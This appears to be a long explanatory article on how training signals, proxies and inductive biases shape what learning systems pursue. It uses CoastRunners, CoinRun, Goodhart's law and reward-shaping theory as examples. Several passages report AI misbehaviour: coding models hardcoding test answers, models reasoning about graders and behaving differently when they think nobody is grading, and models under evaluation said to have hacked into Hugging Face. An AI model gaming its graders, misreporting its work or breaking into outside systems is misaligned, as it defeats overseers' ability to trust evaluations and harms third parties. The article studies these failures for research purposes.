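# How evaluation signals shape a learning system's internal model of what matters

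## Training signals, proxies and learned goals

A training signal is any score or judgement used to adjust a learning system, such as points in a game, a person's rating or a test result. Developers rely on these signals because they can rarely write down what they want in a form that a computer can optimize. Nobody has a formula for a helpful answer or a well-driven car, so developers use a proxy, which is a measurable stand-in. After many small adjustments, the system behaves in ways that score well, but a high score doesn't show what the system has learned to treat as important. It may have learned the goal its designers had in mind, a feature that happened to accompany that goal during training, or, in recent language models, a representation of the grader, meaning whatever assigns the score.

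The designers of a network that reads chest X-rays want it to detect pneumonia, but the training signal measures only whether its output matches the label on each training image. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites a classifier of this kind that learned to recognize which hospital had taken the image. This can happen even when the labels are correct. If pneumonia is far more common at one hospital than another, a network can score well by identifying the hospital, and a correct answer reached that way gets the same score as one based on signs of pneumonia.

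So there are two gaps, one between the intended goal and the signal and one between the signal and what the system learns. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) calls the first gap misspecification, and uses misgeneralization for cases where a model has learned features that worked in training but fail elsewhere. The X-ray network misgeneralized. If a system faithfully maximized citations when its designers wanted good science, the problem would be misspecification.

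Maier and colleagues also use the term "Objective Satisfaction Assumption" for the common belief that a model trained to maximize something does maximize it, which hides the gap between the training signal and what the system learns. Taken literally, the assumption is almost always false, though often for trivial reasons, since a single misclassified image refutes it. The failures that matter here occur because training data is a finite sample. Irrelevant features may accompany relevant ones throughout the sample, and far more functions fit the sample than fit the world. For example, a vision model can learn to treat foliage as a sign of insects and then miss an insect on an unusual background. Researchers use the term goal misgeneralization when the resulting agent competently pursues the wrong goal. The standard example is a game agent that learned to run right instead of seeking a coin.

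### How reward changes a policy

In reinforcement learning, a system acts, receives a number called the reward, and changes so that well-rewarded actions become more likely. The rule it uses to choose actions is called its policy, and today this is usually a neural network. The policy assigns a probability to each action available in a given situation. For a language model, the situation is the text so far, and the action is the next token (a word or a piece of one) or, in many implementations, the whole reply.

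The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) builds its account on a family of methods called policy gradients. The basic version, REINFORCE, dates from 1992 and multiplies three factors:

change in parameters = learning rate × (reward − baseline) × gradient of the log-probability of the action

The parameters are the network's adjustable numbers. The learning rate sets the size of the step. The baseline is a reference level, often the average reward of comparable attempts. It makes the policy move toward actions that did better than usual and away from those that did worse. The gradient is the direction of parameter change that makes the chosen action more likely.

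A policy with one parameter is enough to show how a reward changes action probabilities. Let θ be the preference for the first of two actions, and let the probability of that action be 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). At θ = 0, both actions have probability 0.50. Suppose the policy takes the first action and receives a reward of 1, with a baseline of 0 and a learning rate of 1. The gradient of the action's log-probability is one minus its probability, or 0.5. The preference rises by 1 × (1 − 0) × 0.5 = 0.5, which raises the action's probability to about 0.62. A second rewarded try adds only about 0.38 to the preference, because the action is already more likely, and brings the probability to about 0.71.

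If the second action earns a reward of 0 and the baseline is also 0, trying that action from the starting point leaves θ unchanged, because the product is zero. With a baseline of 0.5, trying either action raises θ by 0.25, because the first action's reward is above the baseline and the second's is below it. The average step is 0.25 with either baseline. The baseline only removes noise, which is why practitioners use one. PPO and GRPO, two algorithms commonly used for language models, limit how far a single update can move the policy but keep the same general form.

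The reward scales the update that the training algorithm makes after the policy has acted. The policy computes its action from the situation alone, and the reward need not be among its inputs. A network that plays a game, for example, may receive only the pixels on the screen. The fact that training raised a system's reward therefore does not show that the system represents reward, let alone wants it.

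The gradient also runs through every parameter that contributed to the action, whatever that contribution was. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the intuition that a high-reward trajectory raises the probability of all the actions in it. Several popular algorithms for training language models give every token in a reply the same credit, so if a reply to a maths problem contains a sound derivation, a needless apology and the right answer, all three become more likely. Over thousands of replies, the effect on the apology should average out, because it will appear in failures too. But a habit that accompanies success every time will keep being reinforced, and nothing in the formula separates it from the skill the designers wanted.

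The reward can come from a person, a program or a reward model, which is a network trained on human or AI judgements to score outputs. For mathematics and code, developers increasingly let a program check the answer. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on an openly documented language model, named this method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). RLVR keeps the objective used in training on human feedback but replaces the reward model with a verification function, which gives a fixed reward if the answer is verifiably correct and zero otherwise. The function might compare a final number with a known solution, or check that a reply meets a constraint in the instructions.

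Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) removes one source of error, the reward model's inaccurate scores, but it does not make the intended goal verifiable. For example, a program can pass twenty unit tests (small automatic checks that run a program on chosen inputs) either by solving the problem or by returning answers from a list of the twenty expected outputs.

### Why a good proxy can fail

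The economist Charles Goodhart remarked in 1975 that an observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse" once people use it for control. Most people know Goodhart's law in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's version, which is that a measure "ceases to be a good measure" once people turn it into a target.

Goodhart's law is easy to accept as a proverb but hard to apply, because many measures remain useful after they become targets. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) work out when the law applies in a very simple model, where measure = goal + discrepancy. They examine how the measure and the goal are related among only the options that score highest on the measure.

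Whether selecting for a high measure keeps improving the goal depends on how often the discrepancy between them takes extreme values. If both the goal and the discrepancy follow normal distributions, huge discrepancies are so rare that a very high measure still indicates a high goal, and the correlation at the top fades extremely slowly. If the goal has an upper limit and the discrepancy has an exponential tail, selection helps for a while, then stops. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call this the weak form of Goodhart's law. The strong form appears when the discrepancy follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's. Huge discrepancies are then common enough to fill the top ranks, where the measure and the goal become negatively correlated and further selection does harm.

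When errors are thick-tailed, they estimate that a proxy with a 0.99 correlation to the goal, which most fields would consider very high, should not be used to select more strictly than the top 14%. Selecting the top 1% safely requires a correlation of about 0.99995.

Most of this assumes that the discrepancy between the proxy and the goal is independent of the goal, which seems optimistic for a trained policy. Training produces behaviour that nobody had seen when the designers chose the proxy, rather than selecting from a fixed pool of options. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of theoretical problems about agents, calls one version of this extremal Goodhart, where optimization pushes into a region in which the proxy no longer correlates with the goal. Regressional Goodhart is milder. For example, a basketball coach who picks players by height alone gets tall players who are somewhat worse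 than their height suggested, but the coach can allow for that in advance. Extremal failures are harder to anticipate because the proxy still correlates with the goal in data from the ordinary range.

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) uses this breakdown to define reward hacking. A reward counts as a proxy if it correlates with the true reward across the situations and actions that some base policy produces. Reward hacking occurs when optimizing the proxy leaves the true reward lower than the base policy's. One test case is a traffic simulator in which a few autonomous cars share the road with human drivers. The true aim is short commutes and the proxy is average speed. Under a model of normal human driving, higher average speed correlates with shorter commutes. When Laidlaw and colleagues used reinforcement learning to maximize average speed, the correlation broke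 down and commutes became longer than under the human-like policy.

### Reward hacking and reward-seeking

Most researchers use "reward hacking" to mean earning high reward in a way the designers did not intend. This sense is looser than the one Laidlaw and colleagues use, and it has no threshold of harm. A coding model that cheats on one task in a hundred but has otherwise improved is reward hacking in the loose sense, though it may not be in the strict one. The loose sense is more useful for questions about learned goals because it describes behavior without specifying its cause.

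Reward-seeking is a claim about the cause. Højmark and colleagues, who work at OpenAI and the safety research group Apollo Research, define it as the degree to which a model represents its grader and conditions its behaviour on what it believes the grader rewards. The grader can be a scoring program in training, an evaluator in a test or a monitor after release. One of the group, Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, complains that people constantly confuse the two terms and gives an example of each combination:

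| | The behaviour is what designers intended | The behaviour is unintended and earns high reward |
|---|---|---|
| **The model acts on beliefs about the grader** | Reward-seeking only: a coding model considers hardcoding the answers to its tests, reasons that a grader would probably catch this, and writes an honest solution. | Both: the model considers the same trick, concludes that it would score higher, and uses it. |
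| **It does not** | Neither: the model solves the task as asked without any thought of the score. | Reward hacking only: a boat in a racing game circles for points, steered by a network with no concept of a grader. |

Meinke describes reward-seeking as active reasoning about reward. Højmark and colleagues use a wider definition, which is better because a model could act on a belief about its grader without spelling it out. They treat reward-seeking as a matter of degree that varies with context. A model might think about graders on programming tasks that resemble its training but hardly at all in ordinary chat. They also leave open whether the model values approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification.

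The problem is in the left-hand column, where an honest solution from a reward-seeker looks the same and earns the same reward as one from a model that simply does the task. Training therefore cannot favor one model over the other. Their behavior should differ once they believe that nobody is grading, or that the grader is easy to fool. Meinke's example is an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI models under evaluation hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He argues that training had surely never rewarded that act, so the models must have derived it from a general pursuit of high scores. This is plausible, but a strong habit of getting past obstacles, with no thought of a grader, could also produce a break-in that training had never rewarded.

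### Three kinds of evidence

To find out what a system has learned, researchers can observe it in situations where the candidate goals call for different actions. For example, an X-ray from a hospital the network has never encountered can help show whether it learned to detect pneumonia or to recognize the hospital. Such tests measure behaviour directly, which is what people ultimately care about, and require no access to the network's internals. However, they distinguish only between the hypotheses the tester thought of, and only on the kind of input tested. Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the narrow range of tasks they evaluated. Language models, unlike X-ray classifiers, may also recognize that they are being tested. In one transcript from the same study, a model reasons that it should side with users over the grader because graders will reward that choice, so it would pass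 a test that scored only its behaviour.

A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict a property from a network's internal activity, such as whether a sentence is in the past tense or whether a coding task has an exploitable test. If the probe does well on new examples, that activity contains information about the property. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that probing between 2016 and 2019 found many kinds of such information, and that researchers still need to be careful about what they conclude from its presence.

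Belinkov (2021) points out in *Probing Classifiers* that when a probe predicts a property from a network's activity, this shows a correlation but not whether the network uses the information. For example, a network trained on X-rays might clearly encode which hospital an image came from but still base its answer on the lungs. A powerful probe can also compute the property itself from simpler information in the network's activity. A probe's failure is also inconclusive, because a simple probe may miss information that the network encodes in a complicated form.

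Interventions test whether a network uses the information it encodes. The researcher changes the network's internal activity and records the effect on its output. Steering adds or subtracts a pattern associated with some concept. Amnesic probing deletes whatever a linear probe could use to predict a property, then measures how the network's performance changes. If the output changes as the hypothesis predicts, the altered activity plays a causal role, at least on those inputs.

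An intervention that removes a property more completely may also do more damage to everything else the network represents, and a change in behaviour could then come from that damage (*The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, 2024). *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports two cases in models that process both images and text. In Chameleon-7B, a probe found information about spatial layout, and an intervention along a single direction in the model's activity worked. In the part of BAGEL that handles understanding, a probe also found the information, but intervening on a single direction or a whole set of directions did not produce a selective effect. The paper's interpretation is that the information was present but entangled with the model's general capacity.

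Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the developer's own safety report on the language model Claude Fable 5, describes significant rates of reasoning about being graded, some of it not put into words. In their summary of the internal evidence, Højmark and colleagues report that linear probes show the model represents more and less hackable environments differently, and that this difference grows over training. They also report that steering against the model's representation of the grader changes its behaviour and lowers the reward it earns in training. The steering result is better evidence than a probe alone could give because it links the representation to behaviour, but it does not show that the grader's approval is the model's goal. Steering may have disturbed other abilities, and a model that worked out what a test checks and used that knowledge to do the job properly could also lose reward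 under the same steering.

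## The racing boat that collected points instead of finishing

CoastRunners is a boat racing computer game. Most players think the aim is to finish the course quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route and doesn't directly reward progress around the course. In 2016 OpenAI included the game in an internal benchmark for reinforcement learning systems. Its researchers trained an agent to play the game and assumed that the score would reflect the informal goal of finishing the race.

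OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, describes how the agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing its movement to hit them just as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way on the track. It still scored on average 20% more than human players, and more than was possible by completing the course in the normal way.

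The agent did not need to understand the scoring to learn to collect points instead of finishing. According to Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, early systems like this one found high-scoring behaviour more or less by accident, and training then reinforced it.

### Why circling was the better policy

OpenAI published no point values for the game, but invented numbers can show how circling comes to beat finishing. Reinforcement learning systems usually count later rewards for less than earlier ones. They do this with a discount factor, a number slightly below 1 that multiplies a reward once for every step of delay. Suppose the factor is 0.99 and a boat that heads for the finish earns 10 points after 20 steps. At the start, that prize is worth

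10 × 0.99^20 ≈ 8.2

Now suppose that circling earns 1 point every four steps, forever:

0.99^4 + 0.99^8 + 0.99^12 + … = 0.99^4 / (1 − 0.99^4) ≈ 24.4

Circling is worth about three times as much as finishing, so it is the better policy under this signal. The boat faces the same choice after every circuit, so leaving is never the better option. Circling pulls ahead on the eleventh circuit, after 44 steps, so the result doesn't require an endless game. Circling is also better at every discount factor. Its advantage is smallest at a factor of about 0.95, where it is still worth 22% more. To make finishing the better choice at 0.99, the designers would have to raise the prize from 10 points to about 30.

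In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) blame such failures on the task specification rather than the learning algorithm. The calculation supports this, since a better algorithm would more reliably settle on circling.

### When a proxy is hackable

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, turned this kind of failure into a formal definition. Let J(π) be the total discounted reward that a policy π earns on average. A proxy and a true reward are hackable if the available policies include some pair, π and π′, for which

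J_proxy(π′) > J_proxy(π) and J_true(π′) < J_true(π)

In other words, some change of policy raises the proxy while lowering the true reward. In CoastRunners, π could be a policy that finishes the race and π′ the one that circles in the lagoon. One such pair is enough to meet the definition, even if training would never move from one policy to the other. Laidlaw and colleagues' definition is stricter because it requires that optimizing the proxy actually does harm.

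Skalse and colleagues illustrate the definition with a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because switching from cleaning the bedroom and kitchen to cleaning only the attic raises the proxy from 0 to 1 and lowers the true reward from 2 to 1. A proxy that assigns 1 each to the attic and bedroom but 0 to the kitchen is unhackable, as long as the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. None of the eight possible cleaning plans scores higher than another on the proxy but lower on the true reward.

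That safety disappears once the robot can act at random. A robot that always cleans only the kitchen gets a proxy reward of 0 and a true reward of 1. If it instead tosses a coin, cleaning the attic on heads and the kitchen on tails, it averages 0.5 on both, so the proxy reward rises while the true reward halves.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens very generally. They call a reward trivial if every policy earns the same amount of it, and two rewards equivalent if they rank all policies in the same order. In an environment with finitely many states and actions, over the set of all stochastic policies (those that may choose actions at random), a pair of rewards is unhackable only if one is trivial or the two are equivalent. A nontrivial proxy that leaves out anything relevant to the ranking is therefore hackable.

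The proof treats a policy's value as a weighted sum. The reward for each action in each state is multiplied by the policy's visit count, which is how often the policy takes that action in that state, with later visits discounted. Small changes to a stochastic policy can shift its visit counts in any direction the environment permits, and for each reward there is one direction in which the policy's value rises fastest. If the proxy and the true reward share this direction, they rank policies identically. Otherwise, some small change raises the policy's value under one and lowers it under the other. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) uses a similar gradient argument to show that agents trained in an inaccurate simulation face the same problem, even when the reward is correct.

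Restricting the set of policies can help, but some natural restrictions don't. A designer might ignore every policy with a low proxy score, assuming a good learning algorithm wouldn't settle on one, or might consider only policies that act almost deterministically. Both sets still allow small adjustments in every direction, so the impossibility result applies to them too. With a finite set of policies, such as all the deterministic ones in a finite environment, there is an unhackable proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* adds a small correction, that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line. The proxy a designer has actually written down may still be hackable, since the result guarantees only that some unhackable one exists.

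Neither case clearly covers a neural network. Its policies are usually stochastic and there are infinitely many of them, but a network with fewer parameters than the game has situations can't adjust its behaviour independently in each situation. The impossibility proof doesn't strictly cover such a network, but that doesn't mean its proxy is safe.

Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is arguably too strict, and that a hackable proxy may never lead to hacking in practice. Solving climate change would score badly on a proxy for washing dishes, but an agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to find that policy. They cite experiments by Pan and colleagues in which optimizing a hand-built proxy led to reward hacking in five of nine settings. The harm a hackable proxy does depends on how easily training reaches the bad policies and how bad they are, and the theorem covers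 neither. In CoastRunners, the lagoon was evidently easy to reach, and circling there meant abandoning the race.

### Extra rewards that leave the best policy alone

Designers often have a good reason to put targets along a course. If the only reward comes at the finish, an agent that starts out moving at random may never reach it and so has nothing to learn from. Reward shaping adds smaller rewards along the way, but carelessly chosen ones can change which policy gets the most reward. Krakovna and colleagues describe the CoastRunners targets as a shaping reward that did this.

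Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that avoids the problem. The designer assigns each state a number called its potential, perhaps an estimate of how close it is to the goal, and adds to the reward for each move

discount × potential of the next state − potential of the current state

Moving to a state of higher potential generally earns a bonus, and moving back costs about as much. Suppose the boat starts at one of four positions around the lagoon, with potentials of 0, 1, 2 and 3, and the discount factor is 0.99. The table shows the added reward for one full circuit:

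| Move between potentials | Added reward | Discounted to the start |
|---|---:|---:|
| 0 to 1 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| 1 to 2 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| 2 to 3 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| 3 to 0 | −3.00 | −2.88 |
| **Whole circuit** | | **0.00** |

The bonuses cancel, as they do on any route, because each state's potential is added when the boat arrives and subtracted when it leaves. Only the starting state's potential remains, provided that the finish has a potential of zero. Klassen (2016) notes in lecture slides that share the paper's title that this shifts the value of every policy from a given starting state by the same amount, so near-optimal policies keep their rank, as does the best one. If the finish is worth 8.2 and this kind of shaping replaces the targets' points, finishing is still worth 8.2 and circling is worth nothing.

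Rewards for targets that keep reappearing can't be potential-based. A potential-based reward must add the same total to every policy that starts in the same place, but in the earlier calculation the targets add 24.4 for a boat that circles and nothing for a boat that stays still. If instead each target gave points only once and a boat had to hit them all before finishing, every finisher would collect the same bonus. Without discounting, awarding a point per target would then be potential-based, with the number of targets hit so far as the potential. Ng and colleagues tested similar potentials in a grid world where an agent had to collect numbered flags in order.

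Klassen quotes an earlier, real example of bad shaping from a 1998 report by Randløv and Alstrøm. They rewarded a simulated cyclist for driving towards a goal but did not punish it for driving away, and it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. In Klassen's simplified version, every step has a reward of −1 and a step towards the goal adds a bonus of 3, so a step forward and a step back total +1. Subtracting 3 for the step back makes the total −2, the same as without shaping.

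Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that without further assumptions about the environment, adding any reward that isn't potential-based may make a worse policy look best. Such a bonus may still be harmless, but a designer needs to know something about the environment to be sure.

Shaping can still change how quickly an agent learns. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora (2011) studied agents that keep a running estimate of how much reward each action will bring. For these agents, potential-based shaping has the same effect as adding the potentials to their initial estimates. It therefore acts as a hint about which actions to try, and experience can override it. In *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Bahrpeyma (2026) points out that the guarantee also assumes the potentials stay fixed. Many current systems,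 however, revise their extra rewards during training.

However, potential-based shaping alone would not have fixed the CoastRunners experiment. It leaves the best policy for the underlying reward unchanged, and by OpenAI's account that reward was the game's own score. The researchers would first have had to replace the score with a reward for finishing. Shaping could then have helped the agent learn to finish.

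### Language models in a small boat race

In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) put language models in a small grid version of the boat race. The models received reward for crossing arrow tiles in the intended direction, while a separate score, hidden from them, measured whether they completed laps. The prompts showed the grid and the available actions but did not explain the aim. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini repeatedly stepped on and off a single arrow tile, and continued even after writing in its reasoning that it had been going back and forth.

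Çağatan and Zhao also trained smaller open models, with 7 billion and 14 billion parameters, directly on the visible reward. Before training, these models scored near the bottom on both measures. After training, they had learned the same back-and-forth movement and reached a visible reward of about 22 and a hidden score near zero. A much larger model without this training went round the course and earned a visible reward of 24 and a hidden score of 48.

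In this race, unlike in CoastRunners, laps earned at least as much reward as looping. Çağatan and Zhao attribute the failure to exploration: the models found the back-and-forth trick immediately and never tried a full lap, so training had no laps to reinforce. An agent that goes in circles may be following the best policy under its signal, or it may have got stuck before finding a better one. Fixing the reward would be enough only in the first case.

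### What the boat could not know

OpenAI described the CoastRunners agent as "prioritizing the acquisition of reward signals" over other measures of success. This is a fair description of the agent's behaviour but misleading about its motives. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), a report by the AI evaluation organisation METR, points out that the agent had no general knowledge of what the objects in the game represented or how people meant the game to be played, so it could not have known that it was reward hacking. It also had no concept of a grader, so this was reward hacking without reward-seeking.

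The boat's behavior is evidence of a faulty signal, not of a system that wants reward. A policy that took only the screen as input would have kept circling if its operators had stopped training and switched off the points but left the screen unchanged. The policy might have learned to go after targets in general, or just a series of turns that worked in that lagoon. Moving the targets could have helped distinguish these possibilities, but OpenAI reported no such test.

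## The game agent that learned to run right instead of seeking the coin

In CoinRun, another video game, the agent learned the wrong goal even though the reward was correct, unlike the reward in the boat race. The player starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which is worth 10 points and is the only way to score. A program generates the levels, so an agent can't succeed by memorizing one sequence of moves.

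Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on 100,000 levels in which the coin always lay at the far right, next to a wall. The agents learned from the pixels on the screen to reach the coin reliably. When the researchers moved the coin to random reachable places, the agents still avoided obstacles competently but generally ignored the coin and went on to the end of the level. This was the first experimental demonstration of goal misgeneralization.

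This failure is hard to see in the raw success rate, because an agent that runs right will hit many coins by accident. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the training and tested their agent on 50,000 levels with moved coins. It got the coin in 59.13% of them. A policy that only moved or jumped to the right got it in 55.50%. The 3.63-point difference may come entirely from the trained agent's skill at avoiding hazards. In one level, the trained agent jumped against the right-hand wall indefinitely, though the coin was visible behind it.

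Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem, and more randomization helped further. The kind of variety also matters. In a related maze game, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a piece of cheese that was always in the upper right corner, and it learned to go to the corner. When they spread the cheese over a region around the corner, the agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large. Going to the corner still brings the agent close to cheese placed nearby, whereas running to the end of a level can take it past a coin in the middle.

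"Run right" is only one description of what the CoinRun agent learned. It might instead have learned to head for the end wall, which the coin had always been next to. To test this, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times and went through every time.

The training algorithm, PPO, also trains a critic, which estimates future reward and helps to judge whether an action did better than expected. The critic gave its highest values to positions just before the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. So the part of the agent that chose actions had learned to move right, and the critic had learned to predict high reward near the wall, but neither had learned to value the coin.

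### When a failure counts as a wrong goal

The formal definition of goal misgeneralization, like all this evidence about the agent's goal, is based on behaviour. Langosco and colleagues ask whether an agent's movements are better explained as the pursuit of some reward or as the output of a simple device with a fixed response to each observation. Goal misgeneralization occurs when the agent earns little of the intended reward but the reward-seeking explanation fits better. In a small grid world, they calculated a 0.9999 probability of goal-directed behaviour for an agent that went to the goal's old location, and 0.07 for one that moved at random until it hit a memorized path. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

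*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) adds that the agent must still be capable of the intended task. In the paper's main example, an agent has to visit coloured spheres in an order that changes each episode. During training, a partner bot visited them in the correct order, and the agent learned to follow it. When the researchers substituted a partner that always took a wrong order, the agent followed it and kept losing points, although standing still would usually have earned 0 or 1. When they instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck, which is a failure of capability rather than a wrong goal.

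Unlike most game agents, this one could observe its past rewards, so its input contained evidence that following its partner was a mistake. But following had always worked in training, so the agent had never learned to stop when its reward fell. Seeing its rewards was not enough to make it pursue them.

### Why the reward could not decide

In the original CoinRun levels, going to the coin and going to the end require the same moves and earn the same points, so the policy-gradient update can't favour one goal over the other. Which goal the agent learns depends on its inductive bias, the tendency of a particular network and training algorithm to find some solutions more readily than others.

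Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn proxies that use simpler features or that come up more often than the reward. For example, they trained an agent to open chests with keys in mazes that had twice as many chests as keys. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, though it could use only half of them. Another agent learned to reach a yellow line and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem 89% of the time, following colour rather than shape.

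An agent may still learn to pursue the proxy even if a few training levels distinguish it from the true goal. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) prove that this can happen when training stops close to the best possible score. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1 and the proxy and the true goal call for different behavior in 2% of training levels. A policy that pursues the proxy everywhere loses at most 0.02 on average. If training can stop at any policy within 0.02 of the best score, it may stop at this one. The theorem shows only that this is possible, so it is compatible with the large benefit of 2% randomization in CoinRun.

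One proposed remedy is to have an adversary choose the levels in which the current policy falls furthest short of the best possible score. A policy that ignores the coin then meets more and more levels in which ignoring it lowers the score. In theory, a policy that comes within 0.02 of the best result against this adversary is within 0.02 of the best score on any mix of the available levels. In grid-world experiments, existing versions of the method were more robust than ordinary training but sometimes failed. The method also requires a correct reward in the unusual levels, where designers are most likely to have made mistakes.

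It can take very little information to identify the intended goal. Armstrong and colleagues used their company's proprietary algorithm to compare the original training data with images from levels where the coin had been moved. The algorithm produced two candidate rewards, one for reaching the coin and one for reaching the right-hand end. A person could choose between them by looking at two pictures, which amounts to one bit of information. After further training on the chosen reward, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of levels. An agent trained on the average of the two rewards, without that choice, got it in 65.42%.

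### How cues compete for value

Animals face a similar ambiguity. If a light and a tone always come on together before food arrives, the food can't show which of them matters. In 1972 the psychologists Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner proposed a rule for how an animal divides the credit:

change in a cue's value = salience × learning rate × (reward − summed value of all cues present)

Salience is how readily the animal learns about a cue. The term in brackets is the prediction error, which neuroscientists later linked to dopamine neurons. All cues present share the same error, so how much value each cue gains depends on how much the others already have.

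If two cues have saliences of 0.3 and 0.1, and the reward and learning rate are both 1, their values after the first trial are 0.30 and 0.10. The prediction error is now 0.60, so the second trial adds 0.18 and 0.06. The first cue always gains three times as much as the second, and learning stops when the values add up to 1, so they end at 0.75 and 0.25. A lower learning rate would slow this down but leave the split unchanged. On its own, the weaker cue would eventually have reached 1. Psychologists call the stronger cue's effect on the weaker one overshadowing.

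An earlier cue can also block learning about a later one, even if the later one is more salient. Suppose the weaker cue appears alone before the reward for 50 trials, so its value rises to 1 − 0.9^50, or about 0.995. When the stronger cue is then added, only 0.005 of prediction error remains. The stronger cue gets three quarters of that, so its value ends at about 0.004 instead of 0.75.

If the right-hand end of a CoinRun level is more salient than the coin, it gains most of the value under the rule. The rule also suggests why a few randomized levels help so much. Once the coin and the end together predict the reward, ordinary levels produce no error and no further learning. A coin in the middle of a level produces a large error, and so does an end without a coin. The errors disappear from every kind of level only when the coin has a value of 1 and the end has a value of 0. This is an analogy,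 since the rule describes reward prediction and the CoinRun policy chooses actions.

### Predicting preferences from training history

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, developed a similar model for neural networks and tested it on 298 agents. The agents moved through randomly generated mazes on an 8-by-8 grid, which they saw as images. Each training maze contained a goal object, such as a red cross. An agent earned 1 point for reaching it and lost 0.1 points for every other step, and episodes lasted at most 200 steps.

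The goals combined three colours with four shapes. Brown and Young trained one agent on each of the 12 combinations, then trained a copy of each agent further on each of eight red or black goals. This gave 108 agents. The other 190 also trained at some point with distractors, objects that earned nothing.

To measure what the agents valued, Brown and Young put them in mazes with two objects and recorded which one, if either, they reached first. They tested 276 pairs, some with a colour or shape that no agent had learned to seek, and ran each pair 100 times. The agents' choices were largely consistent, even though training had never required them to choose between two rewarding objects. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, much like a chess rating, and fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs. On the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties, the scores predicted the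 more frequent choice about 90% of the time.

Shape generally had more influence than colour, whereas the preference for yellow gems over red lines had favoured colour. But the particular features seem to matter more than any general rule about shape and colour. An agent trained on red crosses strongly preferred crosses to other red objects, while one trained on red diamonds had a strong preference for red objects and only a weak preference for diamonds. Black had the least influence of the trained features, perhaps because the maze walls were also black.

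Earlier training left lasting preferences. An agent trained on blue diamonds and then on red crosses still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds, although neither feature was rewarded in the second stage. When the two goals shared a feature, the second stage strengthened the preference for that feature and limited learning about the new one, which resembles blocking. For example, training on red crosses increased the preference for crosses far less in an agent that had already learned to seek another red object than in a new agent. Reversing the order of training could change the final preferences considerably when the goals shared a feature, but had no strong effect when they didn't.

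#### The latent policy gradient method

Brown and Young's method, latent policy gradients, predicts an agent's choices from its training history without running the agent. It replaces the agent's 4.8 million parameters with ten adjustable numbers, w, as many as there are colours and shapes. The value of an object is

v = φ · Sw

where φ is a list of ones and zeros that marks the object's features, and S is a table of fitted numbers called the saliency matrix. S controls how quickly each feature gains value and how far training on one feature affects another. If there is only one object in the maze, the predicted probability that the agent reaches it is p = e^v / (1 + e^v).

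The method then simulates each stage of training as 100 small steps that raise p, with a bonus for keeping some randomness. The weight of this bonus is τ. With no distractor, each step changes w in proportion to

(1 − τv) × p(1 − p) × Sᵀφ

where Sᵀ is S with its rows and columns swapped. The factor (1 − τv) works like the prediction error in the Rescorla–Wagner rule. It shrinks as the goal's total value approaches 1/τ, whichever features supply that value. The fitted τ was 0.698, so learning stops at a value of about 1.43, where the predicted chance of reaching the goal is 81%. The next stage starts from the values that the last one left behind.

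Multiplying S by Sᵀ gives a measure of each feature's salience and of its effect on the other features. Crosses have a salience of 8.9, red 4.5, diamonds 3.5 and black 1.6. These fitted numbers are enough to predict the effects of different training histories. The table shows each feature's value as a fraction of the total at which learning stops. It assumes that all values start at zero and that each stage runs until learning stops.

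| Training history | Red | Cross shape | Diamond shape |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Red diamond only | 0.56 | −0.14 | 0.44 |
| Red cross only | 0.33 | 0.67 | −0.04 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.42 |

When an agent trains only on red crosses, the cross shape overshadows the colour. If it has trained on red diamonds first, red already supplies much of the value, and the cross shape ends with a value of 0.25 instead of 0.67. The diamond shape keeps nearly all its value because training on red crosses gives the agent almost no reason to unlearn it.

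#### How well the predictions held

Brown and Young compared the model with simpler ones by measuring the mismatch between predicted and observed choices, where zero is a perfect match. In one test, they fitted the models to three quarters of the training histories and predicted the rest. In a harder test, they fitted the models only to agents with one stage of training and predicted the behaviour of agents with two.

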